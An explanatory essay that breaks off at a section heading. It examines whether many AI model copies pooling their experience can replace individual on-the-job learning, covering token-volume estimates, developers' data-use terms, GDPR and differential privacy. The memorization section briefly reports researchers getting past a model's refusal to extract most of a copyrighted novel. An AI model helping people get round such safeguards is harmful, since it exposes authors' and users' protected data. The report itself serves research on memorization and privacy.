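# Fleet Learning: Whether AI Copies That Pool Their Experience Need to Learn Like One Person

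## What fleet learning is and the argument for it

Fleet learning is a way of improving an AI model using the experience of many of its copies. A copy is one running instance of the model, and the fleet is all the copies in use at one time, or all the cars or robots that run the model. The developer collects records of what the copies did, uses those records to update one shared model, and sends the result back to every copy. People mostly get better at their work through individual learning, in which a worker makes lasting improvements through their own experience. Much of the disagreement about how soon AI could take over whole jobs is about whether pooling experience across a fleet can substitute for individual learning.

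In her first month, a newly hired accountant posts supplier rebates to the wrong account and a colleague corrects her. By the sixth month she closes the books without help, knows which clients send their invoices late, and can often tell which odd figures are worth a phone call. Nearly all of this knowledge is in her head, so if she leaves, her successor gets a handover file and has to learn most of it again. Now suppose that a thousand copies of a model each keep the books of a different firm for one week. Each copy may learn very little from its week. But the developer gathers the thousand records, which together cover about 38 times as much working time as the accountant's six months, retrains the model on all of them, and some time later gives every firm a copy of the result.

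### What changes when a model learns

These models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Because the weights are numbers, a computer can store the finished set in a very large file and duplicate it exactly. All copies of a model start from the same file.

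Training comes in stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as a collection of radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and is rewarded for desirable ones and penalized for the others. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Fleet learning applies these same methods to records of the model's use.

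A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can refer back to while it writes. It holds the user's instructions and corrections, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. The *Glossary* compares it to working memory.

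This is why a deployed model normally forgets. Answering a user's request doesn't change the model's weights. A user's correction goes into the context and shapes the rest of that session, but the next session starts with an empty context and the same weights. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, gave an example from his work as a podcast host. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, but became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. By the end of the session, what the model had learned about his style was gone, and he would have to start again.

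### Four places to keep a lesson

Suppose one copy learns that a client's rebates belong in a separate account. That lesson can be stored in the current context, in written notes, in that copy's own weights, or in the weights that all the copies share.

The context is the quickest of these, because a single correction is often enough. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens in context, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Some researchers therefore expect that six months on the job will eventually fit inside one very long session, and that nothing will need to go back into the weights. But accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills up, an effect that Anthropic's *Context windows* calls context rot. Context also takes a lot of memory to store. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough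 will be AIs learning on the job* calculates that each token in context takes up about 320 kilobytes in Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. That is about 35 million times the weight storage available for each token of its training data, which was only 0.075 bits because the model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Having so much room per token helps a model learn quickly within a session, but keeping every session open forever would take an impractical amount of memory.

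Written notes get around the limit by keeping only a small part of each session. When a context fills up, the software can ask the model for a summary and continue from that. It can also save a note on Tuesday that a client's rebates go in a separate account, and insert it at the start of Thursday's session. Notes are easy to make, and people can read and correct them. A second copy can use the same note as easily as the first, so a shared folder of notes is already a crude way of pooling experience. Their weakness is what they leave out. Patel compares them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, writing down what went wrong, and handing the page to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He also found that a coding model would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. The saxophone comparison is strongest for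 tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. It applies much less to the rule about rebates, which fits in a sentence.

Changing one copy's own weights comes closest to what happens to the accountant. A developer can fine-tune a firm's copy on that firm's records, for instance by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the shared ones alone. But today's methods of adjusting weights have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need a lot of experience to reach a given level of skill. One working session may give a person more than enough to learn from but be far too little for these methods. As of mid-2026, Dwarkesh Podcast could not point to any deployed model that continuously learned different kinds of things for different users in its weights.

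That leaves the shared weights, where fleet learning stores its lessons. A retraining cycle is one round of collecting experience, updating the model, testing it and releasing it. Developers already run such cycles in some form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that they gather feedback after release and keep fine-tuning, so abilities build up across updates without a new round of pre-training. A particularly clear example is the autocomplete model in the programming tool Cursor, which handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns only which suggested edits programmers accept. Yet according to Dwarkesh Podcast, AI companies waste most of what their models go through at work, because 30 to 50% of their computing power is spent on serving users and does hardly anything to improve the model. Both accounts can be true if the existing cycles use only a small share of these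 interactions, mostly those that are easy to score.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "fleet learning" came into wider use through Tesla. When the company launched its Autopilot driver-assistance software in October 2015, Elon Musk told reporters, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) describes how the cars sent driving data to Tesla over a permanent wireless connection, and how Tesla trained its algorithms on the data, tested them and put them into a later software update. A month later, Nextgov's *Tesla's Self-Driving Car Gets Smarter* (2015) used the term "fleet learning network" and included a driver's account of a car that drifted toward exit ramps a little less each day. This account is one person's impression and cannot show how much of the change came from other people's cars.

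Some of this early fleet learning did not involve training a model. On a car's radar, an overhead sign beyond a rise in the road can look like something the car is about to hit. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reported a plan in which cars would at first only record where such objects stood. Each car's computer would compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the comparison. Several safe passes by different cars would count as evidence that the object was harmless. The result would be an entry in a shared map that applied only to one spot on one road. Retraining shared weights is more ambitious because it is meant to improve a model's performance in places and on tasks that are not in any of the records.

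Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the general argument in 2023 in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, which contrasts brains with digital computers. A brain computes with the quirks of its own physical make-up, so what it knows is useless to any other brain and dies with it. A younger brain can learn from an older one only by imitating what it does, which is why Hinton calls education slow and painful. Digital computers can run the same model identically on different machines, so thousands of copies can each study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

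The contrast is sound as far as the hardware goes. Developers train a large model in a data center by having copies study different datasets and average their changes. But the developers have prepared that material, and a week of bookkeeping may not yield material of the same quality. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton made a stronger claim at a conference in May 2023, that whenever one copy learns anything, all the others know it. This is not true of models in service, because what a copy picks up during a session reaches the others only if someone records it, trains on it and releases the result.

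### The argument in premises

Put together, the case that a fleet has no need of fast learners runs as follows.

1. The copies together gather far more experience than any one person could. Collection is the step that tests this: how much work the copies do, and how much of the record the law and customers' contracts allow a developer to train on.
2. The developer can pool that experience. This requires a training signal in each record, the part that tells the training process what to do more or less of. It also requires a way to fit the lessons of many copies into one set of weights without some of them spoiling others. Scoring and merging are the steps at which it can fail.
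3. The developer pays for the learning once, and copying the result costs almost nothing. Release puts this to the test, because somebody has to check an update before every copy runs it, and until it arrives the copies go on making the old mistake.
4. Whatever one copy needs to know, other copies have mostly met already. Advocates often leave this premise unspoken. It depends on how well lessons carry over from one workplace to another, and on how much of a job is local knowledge, useful in one place or moment and not in general.

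If all four hold, no single copy needs to learn quickly. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* illustrates the point about cost with a would-be programmer who must read all the public code on GitHub to become competent. Nobody would pay to train such a person, but the expense is worth it for a model because it is spread across billions of sessions.

Suppose a person needs time T to learn something, a model needs k times as much experience to learn the same thing, and N copies each gather relevant experience at the person's pace. The fleet then has enough experience after T × k / N, plus however long retraining takes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested numbers of this kind in a comment on Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He wrote that a collective of copies might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn new jobs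 faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. If k is 1,000 and N is 10,000, the fleet needs between two and three weeks, plus retraining time, to learn what takes a person six months. Kokotajlo also assumed that the collective would decide for itself which skills it lacked and build practice tasks for them, which goes well beyond pooling records.

The result is very sensitive to both k and N. Patel estimates that models are about a million times less sample-efficient than people during training, and if k is a million, the same 10,000 copies would need 50 years. His estimate compares a model's whole training with a human upbringing, so it probably overstates what a trained model needs to learn one more skill, though nobody has a firm value for k in ordinary office work. N is also hard to determine, because it counts only the copies that encounter the thing to be learned.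 For a fact about one client of one firm, N is 1, and the rest of the fleet doesn't help. Kokotajlo allowed for this with the extreme example that a collective could not learn to win wars this way, because it would not have a thousand wars to send its copies to.

### Two claims about fleets

Kokotajlo's comment defends the claim that a fleet of slow learners can replace individual learning. People often confuse this with a claim Patel made in 2025 about fast learners. Patel imagined models that learn on the job as well as people do and can also combine what all their copies have learned. One AI would then in effect be learning every job in the world at once, and might become a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

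Patel's claim assumes that AI can learn continually as people do, during use and without losing what it learned before, and then adds merging. The slow-learner claim says that merging makes such learning unnecessary. Patel accepts the first claim but doubts the second. In the same essay, he argued that if AI progress stopped where it stood, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away, even with more data, because models could not build up context the way an employee does. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Quoting him on the power of merged copies to support fleets of slow learners therefore gets his position backwards. Cursor's autocomplete is evidence that slow learners can pool one narrow skill, but it has little bearing on what fast learners would do.

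The claims also differ in how much an extra copy adds. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* relays researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialized agents might bring what they learn at work back to a "hive mind" model, which would merge it. Patel expects diminishing returns from this. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. That seems right for fast learners, since a case they already understand teaches them little the second time. Slow learners need repetition, which the second thousand consultants would provide by seeing similar clients with similar problems.

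## How much experience a fleet produces

A fleet processes far more text than any one person does. Every month, Google's models alone process as much language as 16 million people hear and read while growing up. But a model can process a great deal of text without finding out anything about how to do a job. Adjusting for this under one rough set of assumptions reduces the 16 million to about 5,000, spread across every kind of task that people bring to the models.

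### What one person takes in

Patel estimated on Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. For someone who is awake 16 hours a day, the total by age 18 is

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words,

which fits Patel's round figure of 200 million tokens. The difference between a word and a token is too small to matter here. The 2,000 words are an assumption and not a measurement. At a speaking pace of 150 words a minute they come to about 13 minutes of talk in every waking hour, which seems reasonable for a busy household and too high for someone who spends most of the day alone. Even an error of a factor of two would change little in a comparison that runs to millions.

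Patel's total rises to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens when it includes sight, hearing and the other senses as well as language. He doubts that the extra data explains general intelligence, because deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and are as intelligent as anyone else. The senses matter more for particular jobs. A nurse learns from how a patient looks and an electrician from how a cable feels, and very little of that reaches a chatbot.

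### What the fleets process

The largest public figure comes from Google. In May 2026 the company put its total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its consumer and developer products, as PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, so the comparison with Patel's estimate is

3,200,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 16,000,000 upbringings a month,

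or 192 million a year. If the human figure includes the senses and comes to 100 billion tokens, the result drops to 32,000 a month.

Google's newer figures cover only its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens in a 30-day month. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) gives API rates of 16 billion tokens a minute for the first quarter and 22 billion for the second. Those rates would be between a fifth and a third of the May total if Google counts API tokens and the total in the same way. The rest came from Google's own products, including Search.

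OpenAI publishes figures for users and messages. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. Some people may be counted twice, because a 2025 study by the company counted logins and browser cookies, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains. In July 2025, when the audience was much smaller, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Assuming each message and its reply together averaged 1,000 tokens, people and ChatGPT exchanged about 75 trillion tokens a month. Google's monthly total at about that time was 980 trillion. The two companies' products differ, but a gap that wide suggests that much of Google's total is not conversation.

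The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued in 2025 that token totals mostly measure computing effort and are a poor measure of how much people use the products or what they get out of them. The main reason was the arrival of reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer, even when the user has only typed "Hi". According to an analysis it cites, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. A company that switches its users to such a model can multiply its token total without gaining any users or new tasks.

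### From tokens to usable experience

Nobody has published a breakdown of Google's total showing how much of it a developer could learn from. The estimate below removes five kinds of text in turn, and every share is an assumption made to show how the arithmetic works.

The estimate first excludes repeated readings of the same text. At each step of a session, the model processes the whole context so far. Suppose a copy is reconciling a firm's accounts and each step adds one page. The model processes one page at the first step, two at the second and 19 at the nineteenth, for a total of 190 pages, of which 19 are new. For a session of n steps, the new share is 2 ÷ (n + 1). A single question with a single answer is all new, while a session of 19 steps is one-tenth new, which is the share the estimate keeps.

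The estimate then halves what is left to exclude hidden reasoning. A developer can use this reasoning, for instance by rewarding the lines of thought that led to right answers, but the model wrote it and it contains no new information about the workplace. The Decoder's factor of 17 would justify a much larger cut.

The next cut is for the unrequested summaries that Google places above search results. The searcher typed a few words, perhaps glanced at the summary and moved on. Half is again a guess, and it may be too generous, because a summary is usually a single step and so the first cut removes little.

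Near-duplicate requests are harder to judge. Thousands of people a day ask for nearly the same cover letter, and the ten-thousandth request adds almost no new experience. But slow learners need some repetition, so the estimate includes a quarter of the near-duplicates.

The last and largest cut removes sessions whose outcome nobody records, leaving an estimated one-twentieth. A rough guide to this fraction is the share of requests about programming, mathematics and data analysis, where a session often shows whether the work succeeded because the code runs or the totals agree. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) cites OpenAI data showing that such requests made up 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests in September 2026.

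| Text removed | Share kept (assumption) | Tokens left per month | Human upbringings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 3.2 quadrillion | 16 million |
| Text read again | 1/10 | 320 trillion | 1.6 million |
| Hidden reasoning | 1/2 | 160 trillion | 800,000 |
| Automatic search summaries | 1/2 | 80 trillion | 400,000 |
| Near-duplicate requests | 1/4 | 20 trillion | 100,000 |
| Sessions with no recorded outcome | 1/20 | 1 trillion | 5,000 |

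Because the shares are multiplied together, small errors in them compound. If all five were half as big, the result would be about 160 upbringings a month, and if all five were twice as big, it would be 160,000. Even so, the estimate indicates that the headline figure is probably too high by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

A trillion tokens a month is still a lot of experience. An employee who works 2,000 hours a year at Patel's rate takes in about 4 million words on the job. If the trillion tokens were spread evenly over 1,000 occupations, each would get a billion a month, or 250 working years. If a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person, as Kokotajlo supposed, the fleet would learn each occupation about three times as fast as one employee, not counting any delay for retraining. If models are much less efficient than that, the fleet would learn much more slowly than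 the employee.

### Doing a task and seeing the result

The last cut is so large because reading about a task, or even doing it, teaches little unless the learner finds out how it went. The accountant's mistake with the rebate gave her a situation, an action and, once her colleague corrected her, a consequence. A chat log normally contains only the situation and the action. If a copy suggests the wrong account for the rebate, the log gains a few hundred tokens but not the correction, because the auditor finds the mistake in March, after the user has closed the chat.

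Training on such a log would mostly teach the model to give the answer it already gives. The model could still learn from what the user typed, such as which software small firms use or what they find confusing. This is useful knowledge of the kind that pre-training supplies, but the model wouldn't learn whether its advice worked. Developers can infer success from indirect signs, such as the user's next message, but these are weaker evidence than a colleague's correction.

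The problem is worst for some of the most valuable requests. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems was the most common activity in American work requests to ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, at 21.6%. Often it becomes clear whether a decision was good only weeks later, and outside the chat. Someone who asks whether to drop a supplier is unlikely to come back months later and report how it turned out.

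### Whether the fleet does the right work

The even spread over 1,000 occupations was a simplification, since people bring some kinds of work to a chatbot constantly and others almost never. Rijo reports that in September 2026, practical guidance such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness tips made up 28.1% of consumer ChatGPT requests, and writing made up 21.4%. Images and other media made up 8.8%. Only 32.2% of requests were about work, down from 51.6% in July 2024.

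These figures understate work use because OpenAI left out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex. The sample is a million messages a month from adults with consumer accounts. It also excludes people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, so it is closer to the consumer chats OpenAI could train on than to everything people do with ChatGPT.

Among the work requests, creative thinking came second in the United States at 15.6%, and writing up or recording information third at 11.8%. Rijo notes that working with computers, the category that covers programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7% in a year. The range of activities is slowly widening. Across 74 countries, the ten most common accounted for 56.0% of work requests in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

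Comparing this mix with paid work is difficult. *Working with AI* (2025) attempted it for Microsoft's Bing Copilot by sorting conversations into work activities from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and comparing their frequencies with a rough estimate of how common each activity is in the workforce. The data did not include users' jobs, so drafting a contract counts the same whether a lawyer or a student asks for it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by asking a representative sample of workers which of their own tasks they use AI for. It found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. "Making decisions" is a likely example, since it could cover both an insurer pricing a policy and a warehouse manager rearranging shifts. A model that has learned from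 one may be of little help with the other.

The survey also found that workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. This breadth is encouraging for fleet learning because some copies are already present in most kinds of office work. The gaps are in manual and face-to-face work. Cooks and care workers may ask a chatbot about their work, but the model receives only their questions.

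Volume makes up for some of this unevenness. A task that accounted for one message in a million would have come up 2,500 times a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. If one in 20 of those had a recorded outcome, that would leave 125 usable examples a day, or about 45,000 a year, which is more than a specialist sees in a career. Rare tasks are therefore a smaller obstacle than tasks that never reach the model or whose results are never reported back to it.

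Agents carry out whole tasks with files and software instead of only answering questions, so they should give a fleet more results to learn from. An agent that edits a spreadsheet and runs a check on it sees whether the check passed. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Codex and the related ChatGPT Work still had only about 3% of ChatGPT's total weekly users in September 2026, or just over 35 million, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (三易生活, 2026).

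If agents raised the share of sessions with a recorded outcome from one in 20 to one in five, the estimate of 5,000 upbringings a month would become 20,000. But long sessions involve far more rereading. By the formula above, only 2% of the text in a 99-step session is new. Johnston and colleagues report that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but these employees probably didn't do 13 times as much legal work. As agents spread, token totals will probably grow much faster than the fleet's experience.

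## Which experience may be used for training

The estimates so far assume that a developer can train on every record its copies produce. In practice, contracts with businesses usually forbid training on their records, and individuals can refuse to have theirs used. Training on the permitted records is still risky, because a model can repeat parts of its training data to strangers.

### Who controls the records

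European data protection law distinguishes a controller, the organization that decides what personal data is used for, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. For a personal Claude account, Anthropic is the controller. For a company's account, according to Anthropic, the company is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. If a bookkeeper uses both accounts to ask the same question about a rebate, Anthropic may be free to train on the record from the personal account but not on the one from the company's account.

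Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also prohibit training on a customer's content, which includes what the customer sends and what the model writes back. This content is the customer's confidential information, so Anthropic may use it only to carry out its contract with the customer.

The standard contract forbids fleet learning but still allows something close to individual learning. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* permit fine-tuning on a customer's data if the training is solely for that customer's use. The firm with the unusual rebates could therefore get a copy trained on its own records, but the other 999 firms would not benefit from that training.

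### The terms in late 2026

The main developers treat personal and business accounts in similar ways. The table draws on Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* and a 2026 announcement by GitHub about its programming assistant, Copilot. For Google's business customers, it uses the Google Cloud service terms. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that Cursor's product has been called Grok Build since about the start of December.

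| Product | Personal accounts | What stays out of training | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Training unless the user opts out | Incognito chats, raw files from connected apps | No training unless the firm opts in |
| ChatGPT | Training unless the user opts out | Temporary chats | No training unless the firm opts in |
| Gemini | Training while "Keep Activity" is on | Temporary chats and, by default, audio and live video | No training without the customer's permission |
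| Cursor | Training if "Privacy Mode" is off | Everything done in Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode on by default for teams |
| GitHub Copilot | Training unless the user opts out | Work in repositories that enterprises own | No training |

Two of the consumer defaults are recent. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how Anthropic went from training on users' data only if they opted in to training on it unless they opt out. GitHub changed its default on April 24, 2026. Many people never open the settings page, so a developer that changes the default gains records from users who have made no decision.

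Retention periods differ more. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a five-year limit for chats that users allow the company to train on, which it stores without their names. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but it keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub give no comparable period in their explanations of training.

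The exceptions affect what a fleet can learn. If a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes the same exception for business products. Rated conversations are some of the most useful records because they include the user's judgment. The exclusion of connected apps, by contrast, can remove useful context. Suppose a copy reads a ledger from the user's online storage and corrects it. Unless the user pasted the ledger into the chat, the record that Anthropic may train on could contain the correction without the raw file.

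### Which work goes missing

Under these terms, developers can train on a student's essay more easily than on a bank's loan review. People also do paid work on personal accounts, but employers have reason to stop them. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, for example, approves Copilot for university code only on business licenses. Staff need written permission to use a personal plan and must turn training off.

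GitHub's results suggest that workplace records are valuable for training. GitHub reports that programmers accepted more of its Copilot model's suggestions in several programming languages after it began training on Copilot sessions from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, but it doesn't say how many more. AI developers can often get permission to use their own staff's work, which fills part of the gap, but this gives them plenty of experience of software companies and hardly any of hospitals or insurers.

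In the formula T × k / N, N should therefore count only the copies whose records the developer may use. The earlier example had 10,000 copies and needed two to three weeks. If only one firm in 20 agrees to share, N falls to 500 and the fleet needs a year, plus retraining time.

The firms that agree are also unlikely to be typical. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a program that businesses can opt into. It covers only sessions with the programming agent Claude Code, keeps them for up to two years, and excludes customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to store their data. Such contracts are common where confidentiality matters most, such as in banking and law. Collecting more data from the firms that do share would not correct this bias.

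### European rules on personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. For training on chats, the main options are consent and "legitimate interests", which lets a company proceed without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Google relies on legitimate interests for training on Gemini chats in Europe, and on consent for audio and live recordings.

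The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, explained in its Opinion 28/2024 how to apply this test to AI models. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must weigh that interest against people's rights, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. A chatbot user may well expect the developer to learn from the conversation, but if a landlord pastes a tenant's rent arrears into the chat, the tenant doesn't expect this and will probably never hear of it. Health data and other sensitive data need a further justification, such as explicit consent.

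The GDPR also lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Opt-out switches are more generous, since the user doesn't have to give a reason.

The right to erasure is harder to apply to a model's weights than to a stored chat. When a user deletes a Claude conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days and leaves it out of future training, but doesn't change models already trained on it. In the Board's opinion, such a model is not automatically anonymous, and its status depends on how likely someone is to extract personal data from it. In serious cases, regulators can order a company to delete a model that it trained unlawfully.

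Whether deleting a record removes its influence on a fleet depends on where each retraining cycle starts. If the developer goes back to weights that predate the record and trains on all the records it still has, the deleted record loses its influence at the next release. If each cycle builds on the last one, which takes less compute, some of that influence can persist indefinitely.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, subject to the same balancing test, and would give people an unconditional right to object. Companies would have to try to keep sensitive data out of training sets, but could leave traces if removing them took disproportionate effort and the model did not reveal them. The European Parliament and the member states'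 governments must both approve the amendments before they become law. For fleet learning, the proposal would mainly reduce legal uncertainty about training on consumer chats. Developers would still be bound by their contracts with businesses.

### What a model can repeat

A model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce it nearly word for word. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. That accurately describes how training works, but some passages can still be recovered from the weights.

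In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a book they could recover from commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They recovered about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced about 96% after they got around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped early, and they recovered only 4%.

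A famous novel is close to the worst case for memorization, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web and models memorize repeated text far more readily than text they see once. A model is much less likely to reproduce a single chat about a client's rebates word for word. Anthropic trains its models not to disclose personal data they have picked up, which makes leaks less likely in ordinary use. But the Claude result shows that a determined user can get past a refusal and extract text held in the weights, so companies that worry about leaks have reason to want a limit on what the weights can learn from any one person.

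### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a trained model. Suppose a developer trains once on a set of records D and once on D′, which is the same set without one user's records. Training involves chance, so each set can lead to many different models. Let M be the training process and S any group of possible results, such as all the models that would give a certain answer. The process is differentially private if, for every such pair of sets and every S,

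P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is an allowance for cases where the limit fails, often less than one in a million.

In the usual method for training neural networks this way, the developer calculates at each training step how each user's records would change the weights. To limit each user's influence, the developer clips these changes, shrinking any that exceed a set size down to that size. The developer then sums the clipped changes and adds enough random noise to hide whether any one user took part.

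Suppose each user's contribution is limited to 1 and the noise has a typical size of 5 in the direction of a particular lesson. A lesson from one user is then too small to distinguish from the noise. Ten users with the same lesson can together contribute up to 10, about twice the noise, and a thousand can contribute up to 1,000. Real training has many steps and the noise partly averages out across them, so developers must add enough noise to protect each user over the whole run.

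Under the formula, at an epsilon of 1 and ignoring delta, one user's data can raise the chance of any learned behavior by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Suppose that without the bookkeeper's records there is one chance in 1,000 that the new model will put her client's rebates in the right account. With her records, the chance is at most 2.7 in 1,000, so the model will very probably not learn the lesson. When ten users share a lesson, the factors multiply and the limit becomes e^10, or about 22,000. Raising a chance of one in 1,000 to certainty takes only a factor of 1,000, so the limit no longer has any effect. The model may still fail to learn the lesson, because the signal from ten users may be weak compared with the noise.

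How well differential privacy protects a secret depends on what counts as one user. If ten employees of the same firm all mention a confidential price, limiting each employee's influence on the model does little to protect it. The developer would have to treat the whole firm as one user, and then a lesson would need support from several firms before the model could reliably learn it. Differential privacy therefore suits learning what many workplaces have in common, which is also the part of fleet learning that works best.

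Differential privacy makes models substantially less capable. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-weight model trained under differential privacy from the start, with an epsilon of at most 2. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size. The gap was much smaller on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where VaultGemma scored 68% and Gemma 3 1B scored 74%. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, but the formula would lead us to expect this pattern, since a single fact may appear in only a few documents while common sense is spread across millions.

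Google also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of training passages, checked whether it reproduced the rest, and detected no memorization. But the model's privacy guarantee applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, so someone whose details appear in a hundred stretches has much weaker protection.

A fleet would probably lose less performance than VaultGemma did, because a developer could train the base model normally on public text and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on users' records. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li et al., 2021) found that large pre-trained models fine-tuned with differential privacy could match strong non-private baselines on several language tasks. Those tasks had many examples of the same skill, so an office job full of exceptions would be a harder test.

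### Paying customers to share

If models come to improve mainly through experience from use, developers will want to change these terms. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel predicted that labs may subsidize customers who let models train on their sessions, especially on difficult and economically important work. He compared this to Google giving away search. He also expected that labs may withhold their best models from businesses that refuse.

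The subsidy already exists on a small scale. In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free tokens to organizations that share their API traffic, and OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* listed a 2025 maximum of a million tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. An agent that rereads its context at every step can use up a million tokens in minutes. The offer might attract a small software developer, but probably not a bank.

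No major lab has yet required users to let it train on their data to get access to its best model. GitHub promises that users who opt out of training will keep every Copilot feature. But Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how businesses might react to such a requirement. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it required customers to let it store their conversations for 30 days to detect misuse. The rule had nothing to do with training, yet many businesses declined to use the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic later agreed to let eligible customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts.

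Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of the objections the company heard. A firm that lets a new company store its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Stored records can also end up in court. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. Training would add to these worries, since a firm can ask for its files back but cannot remove what the model learned from them, and its competitors use the same model.

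Patel gives lock-in as another reason for companies to resist. Once a model has spent months learning how a company works, switching suppliers is like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the company's current supplier can raise its prices. He thinks many companies will accept this because the alternative is a model that doesn't improve with use. But the lock-in comes from a copy learning about one customer, which doesn't require sharing anything with the rest of the fleet. A large company with enough bargaining power could pay for private learning and still refuse to let its records be used to train anyone else's model.

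## Turning records of use into a training signal

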